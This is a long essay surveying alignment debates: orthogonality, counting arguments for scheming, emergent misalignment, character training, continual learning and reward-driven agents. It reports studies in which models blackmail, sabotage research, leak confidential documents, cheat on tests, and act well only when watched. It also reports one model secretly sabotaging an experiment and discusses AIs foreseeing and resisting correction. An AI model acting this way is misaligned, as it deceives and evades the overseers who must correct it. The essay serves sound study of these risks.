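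Some philosophers object that intelligence includes moral intelligence. Dung discusses two versions in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* Müller and Cannon argue that people can ask whether their goals are sensible, so an AI that reasons better than people in every way could too, and would see that making paperclips doesn't justify destroying a planet. Railton suspects that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits.

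Dung replies that the thesis is about goals, not moral knowledge. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and have no wish to act on them. It could also be able to reconsider its goals but have no reason to change them. For example, if its only goal is to make paperclips, giving up that goal would result in fewer paperclips.

But people do change their goals after reflection. Dung answers that an AI's goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning, such as a reward that engineers choose. That is plausible for a system trained on a game score, but less clear for a language model, which learns both to reason and about morality from the same books and conversations. Railton's link between the two may be stronger in such a model.

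Another objection comes from metaethics, the study of what morality is. Häggström pointed out that a superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally if objective moral truths exist, it could discover them, and nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. These views are respectable among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey, 65% of them accepted or leaned toward objective moral truths, and 41% toward the link between judgment and motivation.

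Dung thinks this misreads the claim about motivation, which concerns what counts as a moral judgment. An ethics professor might say all the right things and not care about any of them. Philosophers who accept this claim allow that such a professor could exist, but say that the professor isn't making real moral judgments. They would say the same about an AI that declared killing wrong and went on killing, but the AI would be just as dangerous.

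The possibility claim therefore survives both objections. To refute it, someone would have to show that a machine can't learn certain abilities without having certain goals. Reinforcement learning suggests otherwise, at least in games. There, the same method can produce great skill at maximizing almost any score, including the worthless one that kept OpenAI's boat going in circles. Dung leaves open whether this is true of the wide range of real-world skills that a superintelligence would need.

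### The random draw

A 2025 AI Frontiers essay co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib distinguishes a minimal reading of orthogonality from a strong one. On the minimal reading, good goals don't come automatically with ability, so developers should work on both. On the strong reading, powerful AI is very likely to pursue destructive goals without a scientific breakthrough. The strong reading assumes that an AI's goal is drawn at random from all possible goals, and that few of those goals are compatible with human survival.

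In his 2012 paper, Bostrom thought people might predict a superintelligence's goals from, for example, what its designers managed to build in, so he doesn't rely on the goals being drawn at random. He also thought simple goals are easier to build than human-like ones. That is another reason to expect inhuman goals, but it is a claim about engineering and could stop being true if AI is built differently.

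The random draw is likewise an assumption about how goals arise, and a poor one for models pretrained to imitate human writing. Most possible strings of 20 letters are gibberish, but a language model seldom writes gibberish because people seldom do. If a model also picks up its goals by imitation, its likely goals depend on which goals are common in human writing, and filling the solar system with paperclips is rarely one of them.

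The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini made a related argument in 2023. They expected language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, to reduce the risk of catastrophe because people can give such an agent its goal in ordinary English and read the plans it writes.

The second advantage may be shrinking. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model's written plan reveals less about what it is trying to do when the model can work out more silently.

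Human-like goals aren't necessarily safe either. AI Frontiers points out that humans themselves fight wars over resources. A society of AIs with ordinary human motives might compete with people in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), don't accept that imitation makes AI goals human. Mechanize's critical essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* summarizes their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as saying that they expect AIs trained by roughly today's methods to be alien beings with preferences very different from ours. The book's website says training wouldn't give an AI the intended goal because "there are many ways to perform well in training." This is still an argument from the number of possible goals, but it includes only goals that would lead an AI to perform well in training.

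### Counting the goals that pass training

The best-known version of this argument is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. An AI that wants to spend eternity proving theorems will give helpful answers for now if it knows that its developers would retrain it on discovering this goal. The same is true of an AI that wants to count sand or collect stamps. But an AI that values helpfulness for its own sake must have one of a fairly narrow set of goals.

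Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* makes a strict counting argument and a weaker, "hazy" one. The strict argument is that more schemers than non-schemers would get a high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. The hazy argument is that a model could seemingly end up as a schemer in many ways, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we know why training would avoid it. A 2026 post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, gives the general form: if a space has many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

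Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered the counting argument with a parody. Researchers trained a network to add pairs of numbers below 10,000, using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs, and it could then add numbers that were not in its training examples. By the logic of counting, it should have memorized the examples without learning to add. A rule that gets all 992 sums right could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems, so almost all such rules are useless on new problems.

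Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can learn the useless rules. Researchers rewarded a network for failing on new examples, and found versions that were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than a coin toss on others. Some of these were close neighbors of the version that ordinary training finds, which got 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope object that the case for expecting scheming relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to be fair. Elsewhere its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A harmful goal is almost certain if we list a million harmful goals and one good one, but has a probability of 50% if we list only "harmful" and "good". Without the rule, they see very little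 reason to expect scheming, and put the chance that it will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

In the comments, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and others replied that the parody should have counted a network's internal settings, because those are what training adjusts. A simpler rule leaves more of the settings free, so more combinations of settings produce it. In a tiny network whose settings take up 100 bits, a rule that fixes 20 bits leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ combinations produce it. A rule that fixes 40 bits has only 2⁶⁰, about a million times fewer. Addition is far simpler than a table of 100 million arbitrary answers, so on this count we should expect the network to learn to add.

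This defends the counting argument against the parody, but the number of harmful goals no longer settles the question by itself. Suppose 1,000 hidden goals would pass training for every sincere one. If all are equally likely, the chance of a hidden goal is 99.9%. If training makes the sincere goal 10,000 times as likely as any particular hidden one, the chance is about 9%. Training would have to make it about a million times as likely to bring the chance down to the 0.1% that Belrose and Pope suggest. The result depends on which goals training favors, and simplicity could favor either kind. A schemer's goal can be very simple, but deceiving people takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and the false story it tells.

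Addition also differs from scheming in a way that supports Carlsmith's argument. Developers can catch a network that has memorized its examples by giving it new problems, which it will fail. A competent schemer solves the new problems too, because it is trying to pass. It earns the same reward as a sincere model, so other influences on training determine which goal the model ends up with. A commenter who made this point accepted that it has little force for models that can't yet scheme.

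In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent in a simple video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers moved the coin in only about 2% of the training games, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though countless strange rules would have fit the same games. This is encouraging evidence that training can correct ordinary mistakes, but the agent had no model of its own training, so it couldn't have schemed by faking good behavior.

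Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a goal in the sense the counting argument needs. Carlsmith notes that some analyses picture an engine for achieving goals with a slot for the goal, where changing what is in the slot redirects the whole engine. Belrose and Pope think training is more likely to produce many habits that suit particular situations, because maintaining an engine that could serve any goal takes a lot of resources. They imagine a hospital computer that gets possible operation plans from a language model and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the computer searched through enormous numbers of plans, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, but they don't think it would blackmail the hospital's administrator.

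That example is persuasive for a system that only picks from a list. Models that plan for days and revise their plans are closer to Carlsmith's engine, and developers are investing in this flexibility. Whether training for it favors sincere or hidden goals is a factual question, and researchers have begun to measure the pressures that training creates. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for calculating which features of reinforcement learning make a trait more common in a model. The framework is meant to add measurements to a debate that has so far relied mainly on arguments like these.

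### What the older writers predicted

People also disagree about whether the good sense of language models contradicts the classic arguments or is just what they predicted. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should admit that one part of the problem had turned out easier than they expected. He distinguished three things an AI might do:

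- understand human values
- tell people, in a form they can use, how good or bad an outcome is
- care about those values

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he didn't argue that GPT-4 cared about them. His point was about the second item, describing those values. In an old essay, Yudkowsky imagined someone who wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building and gets the wish in a horrible way, because it left out most of what they wanted. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett thought GPT-4 could already judge such outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and that developers could use its judgments as the missing description of human values.

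Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger answered that the hard part was always making an AI care about human values. Soares remembered people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value. According to a reviewer of Barnett's post, Yudkowsky also denies that the essay about the burning building was a parable about AI, and says it was only about how complex human values are. The reviewer found the denial implausible.

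MIRI's 2017 technical agenda supports both sides. It says that a system smart enough to figure out its intended goals isn't sufficient, because its developers must also build it to pursue them. People understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, for example, but use contraception anyway. The agenda also calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, and it proposes that machines learn values from data. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task."

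Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helps to explain how the same people could hold both views. He wrote that an AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in their brains even though it understood that they hadn't meant this. It would care what they meant only as far as that helped it achieve its actual goal, which fits MIRI's reading. But Bostrom also warned developers not to put off giving an AI values until it was clever enough to grasp their intentions, because by then it would resist any change to its goals. While it was still open to correction, it could be too ignorant to know what people meant, so developers would have to specify human values without much help from it.

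Language models reversed this order, since they could discuss ethics sensibly years before they could have prevented anyone from retraining them. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected AI to understand language only when it was about to become dangerous, and Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict that AI would be this good at language so early. Barnett seems to be right about this, and the change matters in practice because developers can now use one model's understanding of human values to train another.

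It still leaves the third item on Barnett's list unresolved. If developers train another system to score well on a model's judgments of good and bad, those judgments also become a proxy, and strong selection could favor behavior that exploits the model's mistakes. MIRI's researchers can fairly say that they always regarded making an AI care as a separate problem, but less fairly that they regarded it as the only one.

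### How well trained values hold up

It is hard to observe directly whether a model cares about human values, but researchers can check whether the values it shows in one situation also guide it in others, including situations its developers never thought of. Hubinger, who defended a version of the counting argument, called most existing models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He wrote that he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human, though it would be close. He remained very worried about future systems.

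Values that look sound can be easy to upset. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. Afterward the models sometimes gave malicious advice about unrelated matters and said that AIs should rule over humans, though nothing in the training examples concerned these subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

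Training probably strengthened a whole character and not just one habit, as with models that learn to cheat on tests, and the control experiment supports this. If so, the result is a problem for developers and also evidence against the idea that an AI's goals are a random draw. The damaged models behaved like the villains common in human writing, rather than acquiring an arbitrary goal like counting sand.

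Deliberately training a model's character can also have side effects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports results from a version of Betley's test on models whose character was trained first on examples and then by reinforcement learning based on a written constitution. None of them showed egregious misalignment, but subtle misalignment appeared in 15.0% to 40.5% of their answers, depending on how the rules were written, compared with 1.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Some flagged answers were merely politically sensitive, so the higher figures may exaggerate the problem. But two of the character-trained models sent confidential documents to an outside address in a test where gpt-oss-20b declined to.

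Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* contains the most detailed evidence on which kinds of training carry over. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often they resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios:

| Additional training | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
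| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

Examples of good behavior helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Most of the improvement came from explanations. The result of training on advice is more impressive, because in that training the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. This training also used about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of examples, and led to better results on a separate, broader audit. Training on advice to other people shouldn't have worked this well if models only memorized the right response to each kind of test.

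Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model trained on documents about Claude's values answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. Even Claude Opus 4.5 did this to some extent. The researchers think the model isn't fully attached to the character its training describes.

Some evidence suggests that such fixes can work beyond a single model or test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't trained against, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the ideas of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

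In December 2026, however, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The results from Kutasov and colleagues are partly consistent with this. They tried many methods and recommended the few that carried over well, and their first attempt, which used examples of good behavior, carried over poorly. But Anthropic had been using the better methods since Claude Opus 4.5, and serious failures still followed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins during cybersecurity tests partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

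The most informative experiment would give a model good values and then put it through long reinforcement learning on unrelated work, but nobody has yet reported doing this. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed to make the model harmless. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic says that Chen's team didn't test whether its gains would last through extensive training on other tasks. Developers now do a great deal of such training, and it rewards success at the task whether or not the model has kept its values.

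### Both halves of the thesis under the three tests

The claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals never depended on a utility function or on goals written in code, so it still applies to language models. It requires only that skill at achieving goals doesn't determine what the goals are. Betley's experiment fits this, because brief training gave capable models very different aims, though it doesn't show whether the same would be true of far more capable minds. If researchers repeatedly tried to give strong models bad goals and each time the models became much worse at reasoning and planning, Railton would have been right about a link between ability and morality, and the claim would be in doubt.

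The claim that a superintelligence will probably have bad goals fails the first test in its original form. It assumed that an AI's goals are drawn at random from all possible goals, which doesn't describe a system that learns from human writing. A defender therefore needs a new premise. The best candidate is that training rewards sincere models and schemers alike, and tends to favor the schemers. The first part is plausible for models that know when they are in training. The second part is so far supported only by argument.

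Current behavior is also evidence against the claim that an AI's goals are a random draw. If goals were mostly a matter of chance, models from different companies should have very different preferences, but Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had similar ones. When models go wrong, they mostly do so in familiar human ways, by cheating, making threats or finding excuses. A defender of the claim can answer that a scheming model would give reassuring answers too. That is possible, but if every good answer could come from a schemer, good answers can't count for or against the claim, and the claim needs some other test.

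In one such test, researchers could train the same model ten times from different random starting settings until all ten earned equal rewards, then compare what they did in unfamiliar situations where they had real freedom and no sign that anyone was watching. If training leaves goals largely to chance, the ten should behave very differently. If they all behaved well, and continued to do so after long training on other tasks, it would be hard to maintain that building AI this way is likely to produce bad goals. If they all behaved badly in the same way, that would also refute the claim that goals are largely left to chance, but it would suggest that training favors bad ones.

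## What another change of paradigm would restore or remove

Language models usually interpret requests sensibly because they learned from people's writing. For the same reason, their goals aren't a random draw from all possible goals. Future systems may learn differently, so an assumption that is false of language models could be true of their successors. A conclusion that now seems refuted would then become plausible again.

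Most of the verdicts depend on four features of a system:

- whether its behavior comes mainly from imitating people or from reward
- whether the reward is a formula in code or a judgment in ordinary language
- how long the tasks are when training rewards their outcomes
- whether it keeps learning after its release

### When reward outweighs imitation

Between GPT-1 and GPT-4, OpenAI scaled up its pretraining about a millionfold. Leading companies then began giving pretrained models large amounts of reinforcement learning, as Toby Ord describes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. Digital Applied's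 *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Cursor used more computing power on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the underlying model.

These figures overstate how much the models have changed. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes points out that most of this computing power goes into generating attempts, while the network's settings change relatively little. In his made-up example, a network with random settings has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a certain difficult proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on human preferences to 1%, and outcome-based reinforcement learning to 30%. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the about 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increases. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly makes a model favor some of the patterns it already has over others.

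Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) explains. In some experiments, the original model solves many of the same problems as the trained one, given enough attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. In other experiments, models that already had separate skills learned new ways to combine them. The answer may depend on what the original model can do. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) studies the question using artificial pretraining data that follows a known grammar, which lets the researchers check every step of a solution.

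Even if training only favors existing patterns, it can change a model's character drastically. Suppose one in 1,000 pieces of a model's work is ruthless and the rest are honest, and each round of training multiplies the odds of ruthless rather than honest work by 1.1, because ruthlessness succeeds slightly more often. After 50 rounds, about 10% of its work is ruthless, and after 100 rounds, about 93%. If better tests reduce the multiplier to 1.01, the share after 100 rounds is still below 0.3%.

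Byrnes thinks pretraining gives a model mostly the ordinary kind of niceness, which lasts when circumstances change. Training on human preferences then removes rude and confused behavior, but it can't distinguish lasting niceness from niceness that ends when betrayal would be advantageous. Outcome-based training then rewards success by any means. Byrnes says developers gain competence by accepting some ruthlessness, at an "exchange rate" that he doesn't know whether they can reduce to zero.

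So far, the rate seems to depend heavily on how developers train their models. OLMo-3 gave fewer instrumental answers after reinforcement learning, and some companies' models cheat far less than others'. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes* (2026), Byrnes still described reinforcement learning as a "thin layer" on top of imitation.

Reinforcement learning might remain a small part of training because it takes so much computing power. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that matching the improvement from 100 times more computing power per answer typically takes 10,000 times more computing power for reinforcement learning. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data are limited, that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o3, and that it enables models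 to do some tasks they couldn't otherwise do with any amount of computing power per answer.

If reward came to outweigh imitation, the goals of AI systems would depend on what developers reward and would not be random, but human writing would give less protection against developers' mistakes. The length of the tasks would also matter, because a model that spends a month running a business might earn more reward if it had money or a backup copy of itself.

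### Systems that keep learning

People continue to learn on the job, but in early 2026 companies still froze the weights of their language models before releasing them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading stored notes, and its network stays the same. The main obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as its weights change to store something new.

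Google has tried several remedies. Its Titans design has a small memory network that updates itself whenever something unexpected happens, while the main network stays fixed. Another design, Nested Learning, has some layers that learn quickly and others slowly. A Nested Learning test model did better than standard ones on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Google didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models probably just forget "a little bit less."

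Interest in the problem has grown since then. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* describes a record of a May 2026 investor meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently called continual learning central to the company's research. DeepSeek has not confirmed the record.

A 2026 post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways an AI's goals could change after release. The first is that developers would no longer choose all of its training material. An AI that learns at work becomes better at whatever its employer rewards, much as people rewarded for billable hours can become less honest about their time. In one experiment, researchers trained a continually learning agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

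The second is reflection. An AI that is supposed to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and might resolve them by putting one aim above the others. It might also start to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, as some people do when they start with ordinary morality and become utilitarians. A frozen model loses any such conclusion when the conversation ends, but an AI that keeps learning could save it and build on it.

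The third is that values could spread between copies of an AI through a shared memory. The researcher Alex Mallen argues that an AI that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on, while an AI with most other values does not. Influence-seeking values could therefore become common even if they started out rare. If one copy in 1,000 had them, and each copy that had them converted one other copy a week, almost every copy would have them after ten weeks.

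Continual learning would make two old assumptions fit much better. One is Omohundro's, that an AI would find and remove its own inconsistencies. A frozen network can't do this permanently, but an AI that reflects and remembers could, which would restore the mechanism behind Omohundro's conclusion. Such an AI still wouldn't necessarily end up ranking everything on one scale, because reflection might instead lead it to firm rules or to the kind of unhelpful repair that Grace described.

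Bostrom's argument that an AI has reason to protect its goals would also apply more directly. An AI that has worked for months probably already has goals, and it can foresee that the next update might change them.

Evidence from tests would also become less useful. At Davos in 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that if models learn after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore." Chan's talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* makes a similar point about alignment methods, many of which assume a single model that doesn't change. Testers could give a model invented memories before release, but months of real experience contain long chains of cause and effect that are hard to fake.

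How serious this is depends on where the AI stores what it learns. If it learns by writing notes in plain English, people can read the notes, delete the bad ones and return the AI to its original state. If it learns by changing its own network without limit, people may be unable to do any of these things. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release AIs that can change their networks without limit to the public, but might use them internally for hard research. Notes also have a drawback, because an AI can copy a text file much more easily than it can steal a network.

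Continual learning could also weaken Wiener's classic worry that a machine will cause a disaster before anyone corrects it, because developers could retrain the AI soon after its first mistake. This would help less if the AI had learned to hide its mistakes.

### The era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton want to replace imitation as the main source of AI's ability. Silver worked on several of DeepMind's game-playing systems, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* summarizes their view that AI has gone through an era of simulation, with systems like AlphaGo, and an era of human data, which began with GPT-3. They date the next era, the era of experience, from 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after learning from constant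 interaction with a program that checks proofs.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that agents will learn over long streams of experience instead of short conversations. They expect these agents to act directly in their environment, receive rewards based on measurable results instead of judgments people make in advance, and reason in ways that aren't limited to human reasoning. If this happened, all four features that matter here would change at once.

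Both researchers now have companies. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's London company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation and intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sutton left another startup in July to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes their goal as an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an October podcast from Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable."

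The funding and the people involved show that this is a serious effort, but not that it will work. AlphaProof is also a weak example of a new paradigm, because a proof checker gives perfect feedback, which most real-world tasks don't provide.

### Why Byrnes expects the old failures to return

Byrnes thinks the most dangerous AI will be "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for a system that can invent new sciences or build a company by the same kind of learning that lets people do so. It would not be a simulated brain, and it would have more in common with MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind system that learned to play games, than with a language model. One part would predict what might happen, another would search for promising plans, and a third, the critic, would estimate how much reward each plan would bring. The actual rewards would then correct the critic's estimates.

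In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he begins by observing that an AI that runs a successful company for years can't be choosing its actions at random. He sees only two explanations for its ability that work in practice. Either the AI does what skilled people would do, or it has goals and searches for actions that achieve them.

A network trained by imitation picks up human habits, because pretraining turns what it observes directly into what it does. Human brains don't work this way, since hearing a sentence and saying it involve different signals. People copy others when they want to. You might try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but probably not if someone you despise does.

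An AI that doesn't learn by imitation wouldn't acquire people's motives just by learning about them. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees Ahmed wait in line and get ice cream learns that waiting in line leads to ice cream. That gives them no reason to join the line unless they already want ice cream, and no reason to care whether Ahmed gets any. Most people care about others to some extent, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. An AI would have similar drives only if its reward function produced them, and nobody knows how to write such a function.

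In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes applies this reasoning to Silver and Sutton's plan. Silver and Sutton suggest that when a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could base the AI's reward on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the formula according to how satisfied the user is. Byrnes answers that the AI could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise endlessly, drugging the user to increase sleep, or attaching the step counter to a paint shaker.

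The AI in Byrnes's example has the common sense to understand what the user wanted, but no reason to act on it. The machine in the old story of the literal genie may lack that common sense. As with Carnot's engine, the old conclusion returns but rests on a different premise.

Silver and Sutton's plan includes the user's feedback to correct such mistakes. Byrnes doubts that this is enough, because people can't penalize behavior they don't notice. A reward based on what they observe can't distinguish a learner following the rule "don't do bad things" from one following "don't get caught". He expects a capable learner to adopt the second rule, behaving well when observed and scheming otherwise.

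Developers of game-playing systems have dealt with bad rewards by watching the system, switching it off and changing the reward. This easily fixes a boat that drives in circles. According to Byrnes, the method stops working once an AI plans well enough to foresee the correction and treat it as an obstacle. This is his answer to Garfinkel's point that nobody can sell a robot that shreds cushions. On this view, products would improve for years, and the remaining faults would be those the AI had a reason to hide.

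Byrnes agrees with Turner that a system's goal can differ from its reward. Some people, for example, refuse an addictive drug even though it would feel good, because they don't want to start craving it. In an AI that never stops learning, rewards would correct most such differences soon after it acted. But the correction would come too late for actions that can't be undone, such as rewriting its own reward function.

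Byrnes thinks it is misleading to infer that developers could use human feedback to reward any AI because it has worked fairly well for language models. A language model already has its abilities from pretraining, so developers can stop before they push it too far toward a faulty reward model. If they do go too far, it may start repeating "bean bean bean", which is useless but harmless. A brain-like system would get its abilities from the reward, so stopping early would leave it incompetent.

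### Objections to a clean break

Critics object that almost any design can combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and that developers would probably do so. The original AlphaGo, for example, started by learning from human games. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment about Alice, who automatically repeats whatever she hears Bob say. He thinks this would make it harder for her to learn, since she could no longer ask whether Bob was talking nonsense. But language models use what they learn from text in contexts quite unlike those in which it appeared, which is much more useful than repeating what Bob says.

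Developers seem likely to combine the two at first, because few companies would ignore a huge supply of human knowledge that makes their product work sooner. But they may not do so for long. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and became stronger than its predecessor, AlphaGo. If imitation eventually holds systems back, competition will push developers to use less of it.

Another objection is that a language model could keep human-like goals while reinforcement learning makes it much more capable. Byrnes answers by imagining millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To invent new sciences, they would need some way to decide which ideas to keep. He argues that they would have to select ideas by their results, and that over the centuries this selection would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

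One commenter replied that people also kept ideas that got results, but didn't all become ruthless because they had social instincts. If pretraining gives a model similar instincts, they could guide what it learns next. This is a good reply in principle, but evolution built people's instincts into every new generation, whereas further training could gradually erase a model's. The commenter also expected developers to create ruthless systems by accident unless they were very careful or very lucky.

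Byrnes doesn't think ruthlessness is inevitable either. He thinks the human brain runs on reinforcement learning, yet most people are reasonably kind. He is also more hopeful than Yudkowsky that an advanced AI could care about how it acts as well as about results. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend, for example, uses their full intelligence to be one and doesn't look for loopholes. His argument is convincing as a warning about systems that learn only from simple measurements, but it doesn't show that companies will build such systems.

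### Which verdicts would flip

The table shows how each feature would affect the present verdicts if the others stayed the same. "Flips" means that a conclusion that doesn't hold for current language models would become plausible, or the reverse.

| Claim | Verdict for current models | Behavior mainly from reward | Reward written in code | Outcomes rewarded over long tasks | Learning after release |
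|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI ranks everything on one scale | Doesn't follow | No clear change | No change | More consistent within tasks | Could flip, through reflection |
| AI will pursue survival, resources and power | Depends on training | Stronger unless the reward discourages it | Little change | Stronger | Stronger, since it has goals to protect |
| AI takes goals literally | Fails for everyday requests | Flips if the reward is also code | Flips if behavior also comes mainly from reward | More room for harm | Depends on who sets the reward |
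| Strong selection on a proxy goes wrong | Holds | Holds, with more at stake | Holds | Holds, and errors are harder to notice | Holds, with new proxies at work |
| A superintelligence could have bad goals | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| A superintelligence will probably have bad goals | Doesn't follow | Could flip | Could flip if behavior also comes mainly from reward | More likely | Could go either way |
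| Rewarded cheating spreads to other behavior | Seen in some models | Probably flips | No clear change | Unclear | Could spread further |

The claim about literal goals would apply again only if systems learned from rewards written in code and no longer learned mostly from people's writing. Developers already use such rewards, but most of a language model's behavior still comes from people's writing. A system that learned entirely from reward might also avoid the problem if a trustworthy language model judged its work, though the judge would then be a proxy that the system could learn to exploit.

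The danger in the last row could disappear. If learning to cheat leads to wider misbehavior because it strengthens a malicious character learned from human writing, a system that had never imitated people would have no such character to strengthen. It might still learn to cheat where cheating is rewarded, but a small error in one reward would be less likely to make it malicious in unrelated situations.

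### Whether today's evidence carries over

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis (2023) argued that people use the word "AI" both for the agents in the classic arguments, which can plan in secret and act on the world as people do, and for the language models that the reassuring evidence is about. Nobody would study the computer opponents in video games from 2000 to learn how a language model works, and Ruthenis thought that we learn just as little about a human-like agent by studying language models.

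Ruthenis believed that the same limits kept language models safe and made them less capable than people. Ruthenis expected developers to eventually remove those limits, perhaps through a seemingly minor adjustment, and to keep believing their systems were safe. This warning is reasonable, because people can stay confident after the facts that justified their confidence have changed. But Ruthenis also predicted that language models trained as they were at the time would never develop agency, however large they became. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since secretly sabotaged an experiment and reasoned about why open resistance would fail. A defender could say that reinforcement learning was the adjustment Ruthenis had in mind, but then language models have become relevant evidence.

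In the comments, one critic accepted that ordinary chatbots' good behavior is weak evidence about more powerful systems, but thought researchers could still learn a lot from careful experiments on current models. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not be accurate but mostly stood by it.

Other researchers have since argued that much of the work on language models would be useful even if the most dangerous systems were of another kind. Tests of behavior alone would need no changes, because researchers could give a new system the same opportunities to cheat and see whether it does. Some methods for examining a network's internal activity might also carry over, because any general system is likely to use only a small part of its knowledge at a time. Language models could also help build and monitor their successors, and this would be safer if the models were trustworthy. Methods that rely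 on reading a model's written reasoning would transfer badly to a system that doesn't write any.

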